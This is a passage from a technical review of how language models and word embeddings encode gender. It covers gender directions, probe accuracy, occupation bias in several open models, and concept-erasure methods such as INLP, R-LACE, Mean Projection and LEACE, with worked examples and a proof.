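In OLMo and Phi, the dot product with the first component gave higher accuracy than the full embedding. A dot product can't contain information that the embedding lacks, so the difference must come from the classifier. Each full embedding has thousands of numbers and the training set has only 329 names, so a classifier can find a combination of numbers that fits the training names but does not work for new ones. The first component avoids most of this problem because the gendered pairs have already picked out a useful direction. A second classifier, naive Bayes, showed the same pattern, scoring 80.3% with OLMo's first component and 71.9% with its full embedding.

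An and colleagues expected the first component and the full embedding to give similar accuracy if the direction captured gender well, and they treat the result as a validation. This shows that the direction is useful, but not that the first component contains all the gender information in a name's vector, because the full embedding's accuracy probably underestimates that information. In Mistral, the full embedding was still 6.2 points more accurate than the first component, which suggests that a good deal of the information lies outside that component. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) reports a similar result in BERT, where a subspace that classified gender well left much gender information outside it.

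The models' own answers are further evidence of missing information. The authors asked each model whether a person with a given name was male or female, and compared the probabilities it gave to the two words. They then correlated the probability of "female" with the share of women among the name's bearers, after spreading the shares out more evenly. The correlation ranged from 0.78 in OLMo to 0.91 in Mistral. When they used the name's projection onto the gender direction instead of the model's answer, the correlations were much lower:

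| Model | Model's answer and share of women | Projection and share of women | Projection and model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The paper describes all of these correlations as strong, but a correlation of 0.40 means that the projection accounts for only 16% of the variation in the share of women among people with each name. Mistral gives the most accurate answers of the four models but has the least informative projection. It must get the gender of names from something the projection mostly misses, which could be another direction, layer or position in the text. The projections come from names in Wikipedia sentences, whereas the answers come from a direct question about gender, which may prompt the model to retrieve information it would not otherwise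 need. The paper doesn't state which layer its embeddings come from, so we can't tell from its results whether a different layer would have done better.

### The trouble with averaging two components

The authors also tested the average of the first two components to see whether capturing gender required both. The average was less accurate than the first component in every model, so they kept only the first. This is a poor test because the average's direction depends on signs that PCA sets arbitrarily. Flipping the sign of the second component turns the average by 90 degrees. In the two-axis example, the average could be either the diagonal that sorts 92% of words correctly or the one that sorts 50%, depending on the sign. The authors orient their final gender directions so that the female end is positive, but they don't describe doing this for the second component before averaging.

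Averaging also gives both components equal weight. When the second contains no gender information, as seems to be the case in Llama, averaging adds its noise to the signal from the first. If the noise is equal on both components, that alone would lower an accuracy of 75% to about 68%. The drop to 64.0% in Llama is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about whether the second component could help if a classifier learned its weight.

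The question matters most for Mistral, because its second component is large and sorted 58.4% of names correctly. A rough calculation that treats the noise as in the two-axis example gives an accuracy of about 68% for the average of the two components with the helpful sign, and about 57% with the unhelpful sign. The actual result was 51.8%, closer to the second figure. This is only a hint that the signs were mismatched, because the second component may be noisier for names than the calculation assumes. The same calculation gives about 69% for a classifier that weights the two projections optimally, only slightly above the 67.8% of the first component alone. An and colleagues did not train such a classifier, so their study, like that of Bhardwaj and colleagues, does not test how much the two components contribute together.

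### How an occupation shifts a name's projection

A direction that separates female from male names can also be used to measure whether context changes how a model represents a name's gender. In one study, researchers used a prompt that gives a person's name and occupation, then asks whether that person is male or female. The prompt repeats the name after the occupation, and in the GPT-type models studied, only this second mention can reflect the occupation. They compared the two mentions' projections onto the direction for 28 occupations, from nurse to rapper. In a widely used dataset of biographies, women are the subjects of 90.9% of those for nurses and 9.6% of those for rappers. Because the second mention may differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the occupation, they also ran the prompt with "person" in place of an occupation.

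In all four models, stereotypically female occupations moved names towards the female end of the direction, and stereotypically male ones moved them towards the male end. The models' probability of answering "female" changed in the same way. A name like Jody, which both women and men use, became more female after "nurse" and more male after "comedian". Clearly gendered names generally moved less than ambiguous ones, although OLMo's answers changed considerably even for clearly gendered names.

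The shift shows that a name's projection onto the direction in a particular sentence depends on stereotypes as well as on the name's gender. This makes the direction useful for studying bias, but measuring the name alone requires many contexts or neutral ones, as in the Wikipedia averages. The result does not establish that movement along the direction causes the change in the answer, because the occupation could affect both separately.

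### A partial match with biased predictions

The last part of the study tests whether projections can reveal bias in a practical task. The models predicted a person's occupation from a short biography without names or gendered pronouns. For each of the 28 occupations, the study used 270 biographies, half of women and half of men, and inserted each of the 470 names into every biography, which made about 3.55 million prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, any difference in predictions between names must come from the names themselves.

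The differences could be large in individual cases. One biography, labelled "pastor" in the dataset, described an author of religious books for sports fans. Llama's answer was "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, but "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete. For a dietitian who specialised in sports nutrition, the answer was "dietitian" with the names Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie, but "personal trainer" with Duc, Hunter and Dakota. The name changed this answer even though the biography still mentioned becoming a new mom.

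The authors measured such bias across all the names with a "bias coefficient", the correlation between how often a model recognised an occupation for each name and how female the name is. It is positive if the model recognises the occupation more often for female names. In Llama it was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, and in Mistral 0.76 for nurses and −0.70 for pastors. The correlations were weaker in OLMo and Phi, where all coefficients were between −0.32 and 0.32.

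The internal coefficient is calculated like the bias coefficient, but it uses the name's projection onto the gender direction instead of how female the name is, and the probability the model gives to the correct occupation instead of the recognition rate. If the projections reflect what drives the bias, occupations with a high bias coefficient should also have a high internal coefficient. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi.

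Despite these averages, projections were clearly a poor guide to bias for some occupations. In Llama, nurses had a bias coefficient of 0.66 but an internal coefficient of only 0.12, so looking only at projections would have missed most of the bias. For accountants, the projections indicated a substantial male bias (−0.42), but the predictions showed little (−0.10). The two coefficients had opposite signs for nine of the 28 occupations, though several of these were close to zero. For surgeons, for example, Llama did better when the name was male, but a more female projection went with a slightly higher probability of the correct answer.

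Even a good match between the internal and bias coefficients would not show that the model uses the direction to make its predictions. A name's projection rises with how female the name is, so it will correlate with anything else that does. If the projection were only a noisy copy of a name's gender, each internal coefficient would tend to be a weaker version of the corresponding bias coefficient, and the two would agree across occupations even if the model did not use the direction. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the vector along the direction and checking whether the predictions change.

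A direction's accuracy in separating names also did not predict how well it tracked bias. Llama's first component sorted names more accurately than Mistral's or Phi's, but it matched biased predictions the least closely of the four. Four models are too few to establish whether the two are related, but they do show that a direction chosen for its accuracy on names may not be the best measure of bias.

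A classifier may also be able to read gender from a model's vectors when that gender has no effect on what the model writes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that ended with a female or male sign-off name. A linear probe on activations averaged over the whole prompt recovered the name's gender with at most 71.7% accuracy, at layer 5. Averaging mixes the name with all the other words, so this figure is not directly comparable with those of An and colleagues. The sign-off names had no effect on the model's responses, whereas a writing style associated with women or men did, and a probe could identify the style with 98.8% accuracy. In the biography task, by contrast, the name belonged to the person whose occupation the model had to guess, and changing it altered the predictions. Whether a model uses the gender of a name therefore seems to depend on the task.

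## How many dimensions must be removed to hide gender from a linear classifier

A theorem from 2023 shows that deleting one direction is enough to hide two classes, such as male and female, from linear classifiers, provided that the direction is the difference between the class averages. Deleting the direction that best sorts words or names by gender can still leave gender easy to detect. The theorem resolves most of the disagreement among published estimates of how many directions must be deleted, which range from one to several hundred, sometimes for the same kind of embedding.

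### The best direction for reading gender

Take a set of vectors from one layer, each labelled female or male. If f is the average female vector and m is the average male vector, the mean-difference direction is

d = f − m

Dividing d by its length gives a gender direction in the strict sense. The discriminant direction also allows for the way the vectors scatter around their averages. Let S be the covariance matrix within each class, a table that lists the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The discriminant direction is

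w = S⁻¹d

where S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. Multiplying by S⁻¹ lowers the weight on noisy directions and raises it on quiet ones. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other direction sorts the vectors as accurately as w. The two directions coincide when the scatter is equal in every direction, but they can differ a great deal when coordinates are correlated.

Suppose the average female vector is (0.5, 0) and the average male vector is (−0.5, 0), so their difference d is (1, 0). The classes are normally distributed and equal in size. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The discriminant direction is then proportional to (1, −0.8).

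The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it cannot separate them by itself. It helps because it can be used to remove much of the noise in the first coordinate. A vector with a high first coordinate might be female, or it might be one of the many vectors for which both coordinates are high. The score x₁ − 0.8x₂ removes much of this ambiguity. It keeps the full gap of 1 between the averages, but its standard deviation is only 0.6. Each average is therefore 0.83 standard deviations from the midpoint, which gives an accuracy of 80%. With the first coordinate alone, the distance is 0.5 standard deviations and the accuracy is 69%.

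| What a linear classifier can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 80% |
| The discriminant direction alone | 80% |
| The mean-difference direction alone | 69% |
| What remains after deleting the discriminant direction | 59% |
| What remains after deleting the mean-difference direction | 50% |

The discriminant direction is better for reading gender than the mean-difference direction, but deleting it hides gender less well. Deleting the discriminant direction leaves the perpendicular line, which runs through (0.8, 1). The two class averages are 0.62 apart on this line and the standard deviation is 1.33, so a classifier can reach 59% accuracy. Deleting the mean-difference direction leaves only the second coordinate, on which the classes are identical.

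The same problem occurs in neuroimaging. A 2014 study by Haufe and colleagues, cited in *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026), showed that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. The second coordinate in the example is such a channel.

Emneby and colleagues also work out when a probe's weight vector will differ in direction from the mean difference. In ordinary least squares, the weight on each principal component is the component's covariance with the label divided by its variance. If two components have the same covariance with the label, but one has a hundredth of the other's variance, the lower-variance component gets a hundred times the weight. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, adds a constant to the divisor. As the penalty grows, the direction of the weight vector approaches that of the covariance with the label, which for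 a female/male label is the mean-difference direction. Probes trained on the same vectors with different penalties can therefore give quite different gender directions.

The gap between the two directions varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression directions with mean differences in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. Even a small gap matters for removal, because deleting a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to d leaves 20% of the length of d. At a similarity of 0.80, 60% remains.

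### Deleting one classifier after another

The best-known method of removal deletes the directions that classifiers use. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call it iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors that have no component along its weights, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. The method runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
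2. Subtract from every vector its projection onto the classifier's weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the results.
4. Repeat until the new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger class.

Each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds with a two-class classifier delete n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on static GloVe embeddings of 7,500 neutral words and the 7,500 most female and 7,500 most male words, as measured by projection onto the he/she difference. A linear classifier initially separated the female words from the male words perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. For BERT's 768-dimensional vectors of short biographies, they used 300 classifiers. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

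The example with two coordinates suggests a different reason for the large number of rounds. The first round deletes the discriminant direction and leaves an accuracy of 59%, so the second round has to delete the only direction left. INLP destroys both dimensions, although deleting the first coordinate would have been enough. In general, INLP cannot finish until the span of the deleted directions contains d. Each round deletes a weight vector that points partly away from d, and the next classifier can use whatever part of d remains. The number of rounds therefore depends on how far the weight vectors point away from d, and it can be large even if the genders differ along only one dimension.

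The type of classifier can make this worse. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains this using the support vector machine, the main classifier in the INLP experiments. It finds the widest gap between two classes, so when the classes are separable, only the vectors at their edges determine its weights. Removing the direction of the weight vector closes the gap at the edges, but most vectors in one class can still lie well to one side of most vectors in the other.

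### Experiments that needed only one dimension

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats removal as a game. One player deletes a fixed number of dimensions to maximize the loss of the best linear classifier that the other player can train on what is left. If the classifier is a linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the covariance between the vectors and the label, which is parallel to d when there are two classes. INLP's first round would instead delete the direction of the best regression weights, which is the discriminant direction, so the paper proves that INLP may delete more dimensions than necessary.

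The researchers found no exact solution for logistic regression, so their method, R-LACE, searches for a good projection step by step. On GloVe, deleting a single dimension with R-LACE brought accuracy for gender down to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20. The contrast was even larger for the biographies, where always guessing the larger class would score 53.5%:

| Removal from BERT's vectors | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
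|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Removing the first dimension INLP finds has almost no effect on how well a linear classifier can predict gender. By the time INLP has removed enough dimensions to hide gender, it has also removed a good deal of information about professions, which R-LACE mostly preserves.

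Gender also remained easy to detect after removing directions derived from the gendered word pairs of the 2016 recipe. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that deleting up to ten principal components derived from the pairs did not significantly change accuracy on GloVe. *Null It Out* reports 80.7% accuracy after deleting the ten pair differences themselves, against 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Ten differences and ten components should span almost the same space, so it is unclear why one paper found a moderate effect and the other almost none.

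A likely reason is that the difference between the averages of the masculine and feminine words in the 15,000-word test set does not lie in the space spanned by the pairs. The researchers chose these words for their extreme projections onto the he/she difference. Words at opposite extremes also tend to differ in whatever correlates with that projection, such as topic, which separates their averages in other directions. Hiding the gender of a set of words requires removing the difference between that set's own averages, and a few pronouns and family terms may give only a rough approximation of it.

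Mean Projection, a method by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, computes this difference, d, and removes it from the embeddings without a classifier or a search. It takes one projection for two classes, or two if neutral words form a third class. On the GloVe data, a linear classifier scored 34.1% after Mean Projection and 34.9% after INLP, both close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three classes.

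INLP raised the correlation between GloVe similarities and human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection left it at 0.373. INLP also reduced gender associations more than Mean Projection did in two of three association tests. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements when they followed Mean Projection with projections along random directions, so these gains are no evidence that the additional directions INLP removes have anything to do with gender.

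### Why equal averages are enough

R-LACE and Mean Projection showed that removing one dimension could be enough on particular data. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is true in general and bases its removal method, least-squares concept erasure, on the proof.

A linear classifier gives each vector x a score s = a · x + b, where a is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses a and b to minimise the average loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The usual losses, including those for logistic regression, support vector machines and least squares, are convex, so replacing the scores of vectors that share a label with the average of those scores never increases their average loss.

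The theorem for two classes is that f = m if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A constant guess gives every vector the same score.

Suppose first that f = m:

1. The average score of the female vectors is a · f + b, and that of the male vectors is a · m + b. Since f = m, these are the same number, c.
2. By convexity, the female vectors' average loss is at least what it would be if each of them had the score c. The same is true of the male vectors.
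3. The classifier's loss is therefore at least that of a rule that gives every vector the score c. This rule is a constant guess, so the classifier cannot beat the best constant guess.

Now suppose that f and m differ. It is enough to find one convex loss for which some linear classifier beats every constant guess, and the logistic loss will do:

1. Let p be the proportion of female vectors. The best constant guess gives each vector a probability p of being female. It is a linear classifier with a = 0.
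2. Change the weights slightly, to a = td, where t is a small positive number. This adds t(d · x) to the score of each vector x.
3. The logistic loss changes with the score at a rate equal to the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for female and 0 for male. At the starting point, this rate is p − 1 for female vectors and p for male ones.
4. Multiplying each rate by d · x and averaging over all vectors gives −p(1 − p)(d · f − d · m), which equals −p(1 − p)(d · d).
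5. This is negative unless d is zero, so a small enough step lowers the loss, and the new classifier beats the best constant guess.

The two averages differ by d, so any linear map that sends d to zero makes them equal, and such a map needs to delete only one dimension. With k classes, at most k − 1 dimensions must be deleted. *LEACE* illustrates this with 18 part-of-speech labels in BERT. Its new method deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and classifiers could still do better than guessing the most common label.

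The theorem also justifies using mean differences outside work on gender. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, uses it to connect the difference between the two classes' averages with the best direction to erase.

### The smallest change that hides gender

Many linear maps send d to zero, and Mean Projection is the simplest of them. LEACE chooses the map that changes the vectors least. For two classes, its formula reduces to

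x′ = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · d)] d

where μ is the average of all the vectors and w is the discriminant direction. The formula uses w to measure how far x lies towards the female side, then moves x back along d in proportion. Before the move, the female and male averages differ by d, so their scores along w differ by w · d. The formula therefore shifts one average relative to the other by exactly d, and they end up in the same place.

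Among all linear maps that make the two averages equal, with or without a constant shift, LEACE minimises the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors, even if some coordinates count more than others in the distance. It is an oblique projection, so the vectors do not usually move at right angles to the surface they land on. Hiding gender only requires sending d to zero, which leaves room to choose a surface closer to the data than the one a right-angled projection would use. Earlier researchers had assumed that right-angled projections were best because they move a vector to the nearest point on a given surface.

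In the two-coordinate example, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂). It replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, which contains no gender information. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for Mean Projection, which sets the first coordinate to zero. After either edit, a linear classifier predicts gender with 50% accuracy.

LEACE and deleting the discriminant direction both put all the vectors on the line through (0.8, 1). LEACE moves them along d, which brings the two averages together at (0, 0). Deleting the discriminant direction moves them along w, which leaves the averages at (0.20, 0.24) and (−0.20, −0.24), so accuracy is still 59%.

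The benefit of the smaller change depends on how the edited vectors are used. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) shows that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions after LEACE as after other methods that delete the same directions. Retraining compensates for the difference between the maps. If the edited vectors go back into a model whose weights stay fixed, the model can't compensate, and a larger change is more likely to disturb other information.

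### What deleting one direction leaves behind

The theorem is about average loss, not accuracy. Suppose that three quarters of the female vectors have a projection of 1 onto some direction and the rest have −3, while three quarters of the male vectors have −1 and the rest have 3. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on a convex loss. A threshold at 0 still classifies 75% of the vectors correctly, but ordinary training would not find it because the constant guess already minimises the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about ranking measures, which can also detect differences between classes with equal averages.

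A few outliers can create this situation by pulling an average away from most of its class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose a second method that replaces the averages with Tukey medians, points that lie deep inside each class in every direction. They prove that this method forces nearly as many errors as any single deletion can in the worst case, but Tukey medians are very slow to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

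The guarantee also holds only for the vectors used to compute the averages. In new data the averages will be slightly different, and small errors add up over hundreds of dimensions. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance in 768 dimensions, and a researcher estimates d from 1,000 vectors of each class. After the estimated direction is deleted, the best linear classifier could still classify about 73% of new vectors correctly. With 100,000 vectors of each class, this falls to about 52%. Word lists in this field often contain only a few hundred words, while the biography dataset has more than 250,000 training examples. The size of that dataset may help explain why *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* found little leakage from LEACE on unseen biographies in BERT.

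Gender can also remain readable within a subgroup. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the reverse is true of the men. To hide gender within each profession, female and male nurses must have the same average embedding, n, and female and male surgeons must have the same average embedding, g. The overall average is then 0.8n + 0.2g for women and 0.2n + 0.8g for men. These differ by 0.6(n − g), so they are equal only if n = g, and then a linear classifier cannot distinguish nurses from surgeons. One can therefore hide gender overall or within each profession, but doing both removes the linear information about profession. He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a two-class task is associated with the attribute to be hidden.

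Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of INLP's 300 classifiers on BERT using biographies from a single randomly chosen profession, because they wanted to hide gender within professions as well as overall. This goal may partly explain the large number of classifiers. Making the female and male averages equal in each of the 28 professions could take up to 28 directions, one per profession. The number of dimensions to remove therefore depends on what one wants to hide, though 28 is still far fewer than 300.

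In the earlier example, pronouns and names encode gender along separate axes. Deleting the overall mean difference hides gender in the mixed list but not among the pronouns or names alone, so the theorem does not establish that gender occupies one dimension. The one-direction result also assumes a label with two values, and hiding a label with three can require removing a second direction.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers that read the edited vectors directly. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender with over 99% accuracy after linear removal. *LEACE* notes that even a chain of linear classifiers can get around the guarantee. The probabilities that one classifier assigns to several professions are a nonlinear function of the vectors, so a second classifier may be able to read gender from them.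 The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so gender hidden from linear classifiers at one layer may become detectable again at the next.

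## How much gender information lies inside and outside the direction

A direction can separate female from male texts almost perfectly even when the rest of the embedding separates them just as well. Gender separability scores only the projection onto the direction, so it does not show whether the direction contains all of a model's gender information. Researchers test this by training one probe on the direction and another on what is left after removing it.

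### Four measures of a subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater do this in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They split each embedding into a candidate gender subspace and everything outside it, then train linear probes on both parts. Some probes predict gender and others predict a second property, in this case profession. The results give four measures:

- Retention is the accuracy for gender inside the subspace.
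- Leakage is the accuracy for gender outside the subspace.
- Purity is the error rate for profession inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate for profession outside the subspace.

A good gender subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. A probe that reads the whole embedding and a rule that always guesses the most common label set the limits of these measures. On BERT embeddings of short biographies, the probe has 99.1% accuracy for gender and a 25.3% error rate for profession. The rule has 53.5% accuracy for gender and a 70.0% error rate for profession.

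| Measure | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 99.1% | 53.5% |
| Leakage | 53.5% | 99.1% |
| Purity | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Interference | 25.3% | 70.0% |

The study finds the subspace on one set of biographies, trains the probes on a second and tests them on a third. Earlier work on removal often used the same texts for the first two steps, which guarantees that LEACE has no leakage. With separate sets, the leakage figure also shows whether a subspace works on new texts.

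### Two subspaces with the same retention

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways to find the gender subspace, with random directions as a baseline. Logistic regression and discriminant analysis are used to find the direction that best separates the classes. A third method takes the span of the female and male averages, and a fourth computes the covariance between the embeddings and the label, which for two classes gives the mean-difference direction. The fifth is LEACE.

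| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Span of the two averages | 99.2% | 58.2% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| Covariance with the label | 99.1% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Random | 60.3% | 99.1% | 70.0% | 25.3% |

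All five methods have almost the same retention, but their leakage differs by 40 points. After the logistic regression subspace is removed, a new probe can still predict gender about as well as before.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose an embedding contains the same value twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new one can read the second. In Jiang's experiments on small models that count brackets or track whether a number is odd or even, a new probe recovered the original accuracy every time.

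The example also works with noise. Suppose the average female vector is (1, 1), the average male vector is (−1, −1), and each coordinate varies independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Diagonal through both averages | over 99.9% | 50% |

Both lines separate the classes almost perfectly, but only removing the diagonal removes both copies. With noise this simple, a well-trained probe would learn the diagonal. In BERT, the noise is correlated across coordinates, which shifts a probe's weights away from the mean difference.

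LEACE has the high retention of discriminant analysis and the low leakage of the covariance method because it uses both directions. It removes a multiple of the mean difference from each vector, and the size of that multiple is the vector's discriminant score. A probe trained on the removed part therefore uses the same number as a probe trained on the discriminant direction.

There is therefore no good basis for calling the logistic regression line "the" gender subspace of BERT, because the mean-difference line separates the biographies just as well and points in a different direction. Naowarat and colleagues warn that this affects studies that measure geometry, such as the angle between a gender subspace and a profession subspace, because a result for one high-retention subspace may not hold for another. Requiring low leakage narrows the choice much further, because it means deleting the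 difference between the averages. Each set of texts has only one such difference, though it may vary from one set to another.

LEACE's leakage of 58.6% is still about five points above the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. The slight difference between the averages of the new biographies and those of the biographies LEACE used probably explains little of this gap. In a rough calculation with normally distributed classes of this size, that sampling error would raise a probe's accuracy to only about 54%, and the cause of the rest of the gap is unclear.

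### What random directions reveal

The random subspace has the best possible purity and interference, although it has little to do with gender. A gender subspace has only one or two dimensions, which are too few to identify 28 professions, and removing them seldom does damage. Good scores on these two measures for such a small subspace are therefore weak evidence that gender and profession are separate in BERT. Only the span of the two averages scores noticeably worse, probably because its second dimension contains the offset that all the vectors share.

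Naowarat and colleagues also estimated profession subspaces, which have up to 28 dimensions, and tested how well a probe could predict gender from them. The probe was 73.4% accurate with LEACE's profession subspace, and removing that subspace from the embeddings lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from what remained from 99.1% to 84.9%. Profession and gender clearly overlap, as expected in biographies where most nurses are women.

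As a baseline for this test, a probe predicted gender from 28 random directions with 95.4% accuracy. Gender information is spread across so many coordinates of BERT's embeddings that a few dozen arbitrary projections are enough to recover it. A high retention score is therefore far from enough to show that a subspace of that size is special.

### A model trained to predict professions

The results were different when the study used BERT models that had received further training, or fine-tuning, to predict professions from biographies. These are averages over five such models:

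| Subspace | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 96.1% | – |
| Logistic regression | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| Discriminant analysis | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| Covariance with the label | 72.9% | 67.8% |
| LEACE | 95.9% | 68.5% |
| Random | 55.3% | 96.1% |

LEACE's leakage rises to 68.5%, about a third of the way from the best case to the worst. The averages LEACE took from its biographies evidently do not hold for new ones. If the model was fine-tuned on those same biographies, it may represent them differently from texts it was not trained on, which would make the averages misleading. The study does not test this explanation.

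With the covariance method, by contrast, a probe scores 72.9% on the mean-difference direction, 67.8% on everything outside it, and 96.1% on the two together. Much of the linear information about gender is therefore available only when the two parts are combined. The projection onto the mean difference is noisy, and a probe needs the other coordinates to cancel the noise. Fine-tuning may have added to this noise by spreading the professions further apart, since the women and men in the dataset also differ in their mix of professions. Retention and leakage therefore do not add up to a fixed total, and both can be low even when a probe can predict gender accurately from the whole embedding.

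### Words that still cluster by gender

Researchers knew well before these measures existed that gender information could survive the removal of a direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the Google News embedding after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction from its neutral words. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male of these words, judged by their projection onto the he/she difference before the removal, and used k-means to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal.

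Removing a single gender direction leaves most distances between neutral words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted the male words among each profession's nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the profession's original projection onto the gender direction. Removing the direction lowered the correlation only from 0.747 to 0.606. They concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

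They found a similar pattern in a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop that coordinate. Without it, the clusters still matched gender for 85.6% of the words.

The clusters do not show that embeddings encode gender nonlinearly, although these results are sometimes taken as evidence that they do. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat, and a linear classifier could separate the words at least as well. More likely, the deleted direction, which came from ten word pairs, missed much of the difference between the male and female averages of these 1,000 words. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier with a curved boundary, which labelled new words with 88.9% accuracy after the direction was removed, but they did not compare it with a linear one.

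### Attempts to remove curved structure

Vargas and Cotterell built a nonlinear version of the 2016 method with kernel PCA, which replaces the dot product of two embeddings with a function called a kernel. The kernel equals a dot product in a larger space whose coordinates are nonlinear functions of the original ones, such as their products. A flat subspace of the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original space, so deleting a component in the larger space can remove structure that no single direction in the original captures.

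Among their tests, they repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classification experiment. These are the accuracies on new words for a classifier with a curved boundary:

| Removal | Google News | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Linear | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| Gaussian kernel | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 71.5% | 75.3% |
| Laplace kernel | 72.0% | 91.4% |

The kernels do no better than the linear method, and the Laplace kernel does much worse on GloVe. Vargas and Cotterell took this and their other tests as support for a linear gender subspace. However, every version leaves gender predictable well above the 50% expected by chance. Kernel PCA on a few word pairs did not find the remaining information, but this does not show that the information is linear. The figure for linear removal also depends on the setup, as it is almost 19 points below Gonen and Goldberg's for the same embedding.

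Two years later, in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues used kernels differently, training the removal against a classifier that was itself trained to recover gender from the GloVe embeddings of thousands of labelled words. This worked against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, whose accuracy fell to 59% with a polynomial kernel, for example. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings could still recover gender with 98% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the removal had used.

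Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that the protection is so narrow because a kernel method removes information linearly in the larger space, which blocks only classifiers that are linear in that space. A classifier that combines the same features nonlinearly, or uses different ones, can still recover the information.

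The two kernel studies can both be right because they mostly measure different things. Ravfogel and colleagues also ran the Word Embedding Association Test to compare how female and male names are associated with words for the sciences and the arts. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one. So linear removal may weaken these associations as well as kernel removal does, even though neither hides gender from a neural network.

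### Why equal averages do not stop a nonlinear classifier

In the earlier example with pronouns and names, deleting the overall mean difference left one diagonal, with female pronouns and male names on its positive side. If another coordinate shows whether each word is a pronoun or a name, a nonlinear classifier can label pronouns on the positive side female, reverse the rule for names, and sort 92% of the words correctly. No linear classifier can do the same, because the gender that the positive side indicates depends on whether the word is a pronoun or a name.

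Profession could play the same role in biographies, because a classifier that can recognise nurses can apply a separate rule to them. A plot by Akbari and colleagues fits this account. It shows that biographies of women and men still form separate groups within each profession after several earlier nonlinear removal methods are applied.

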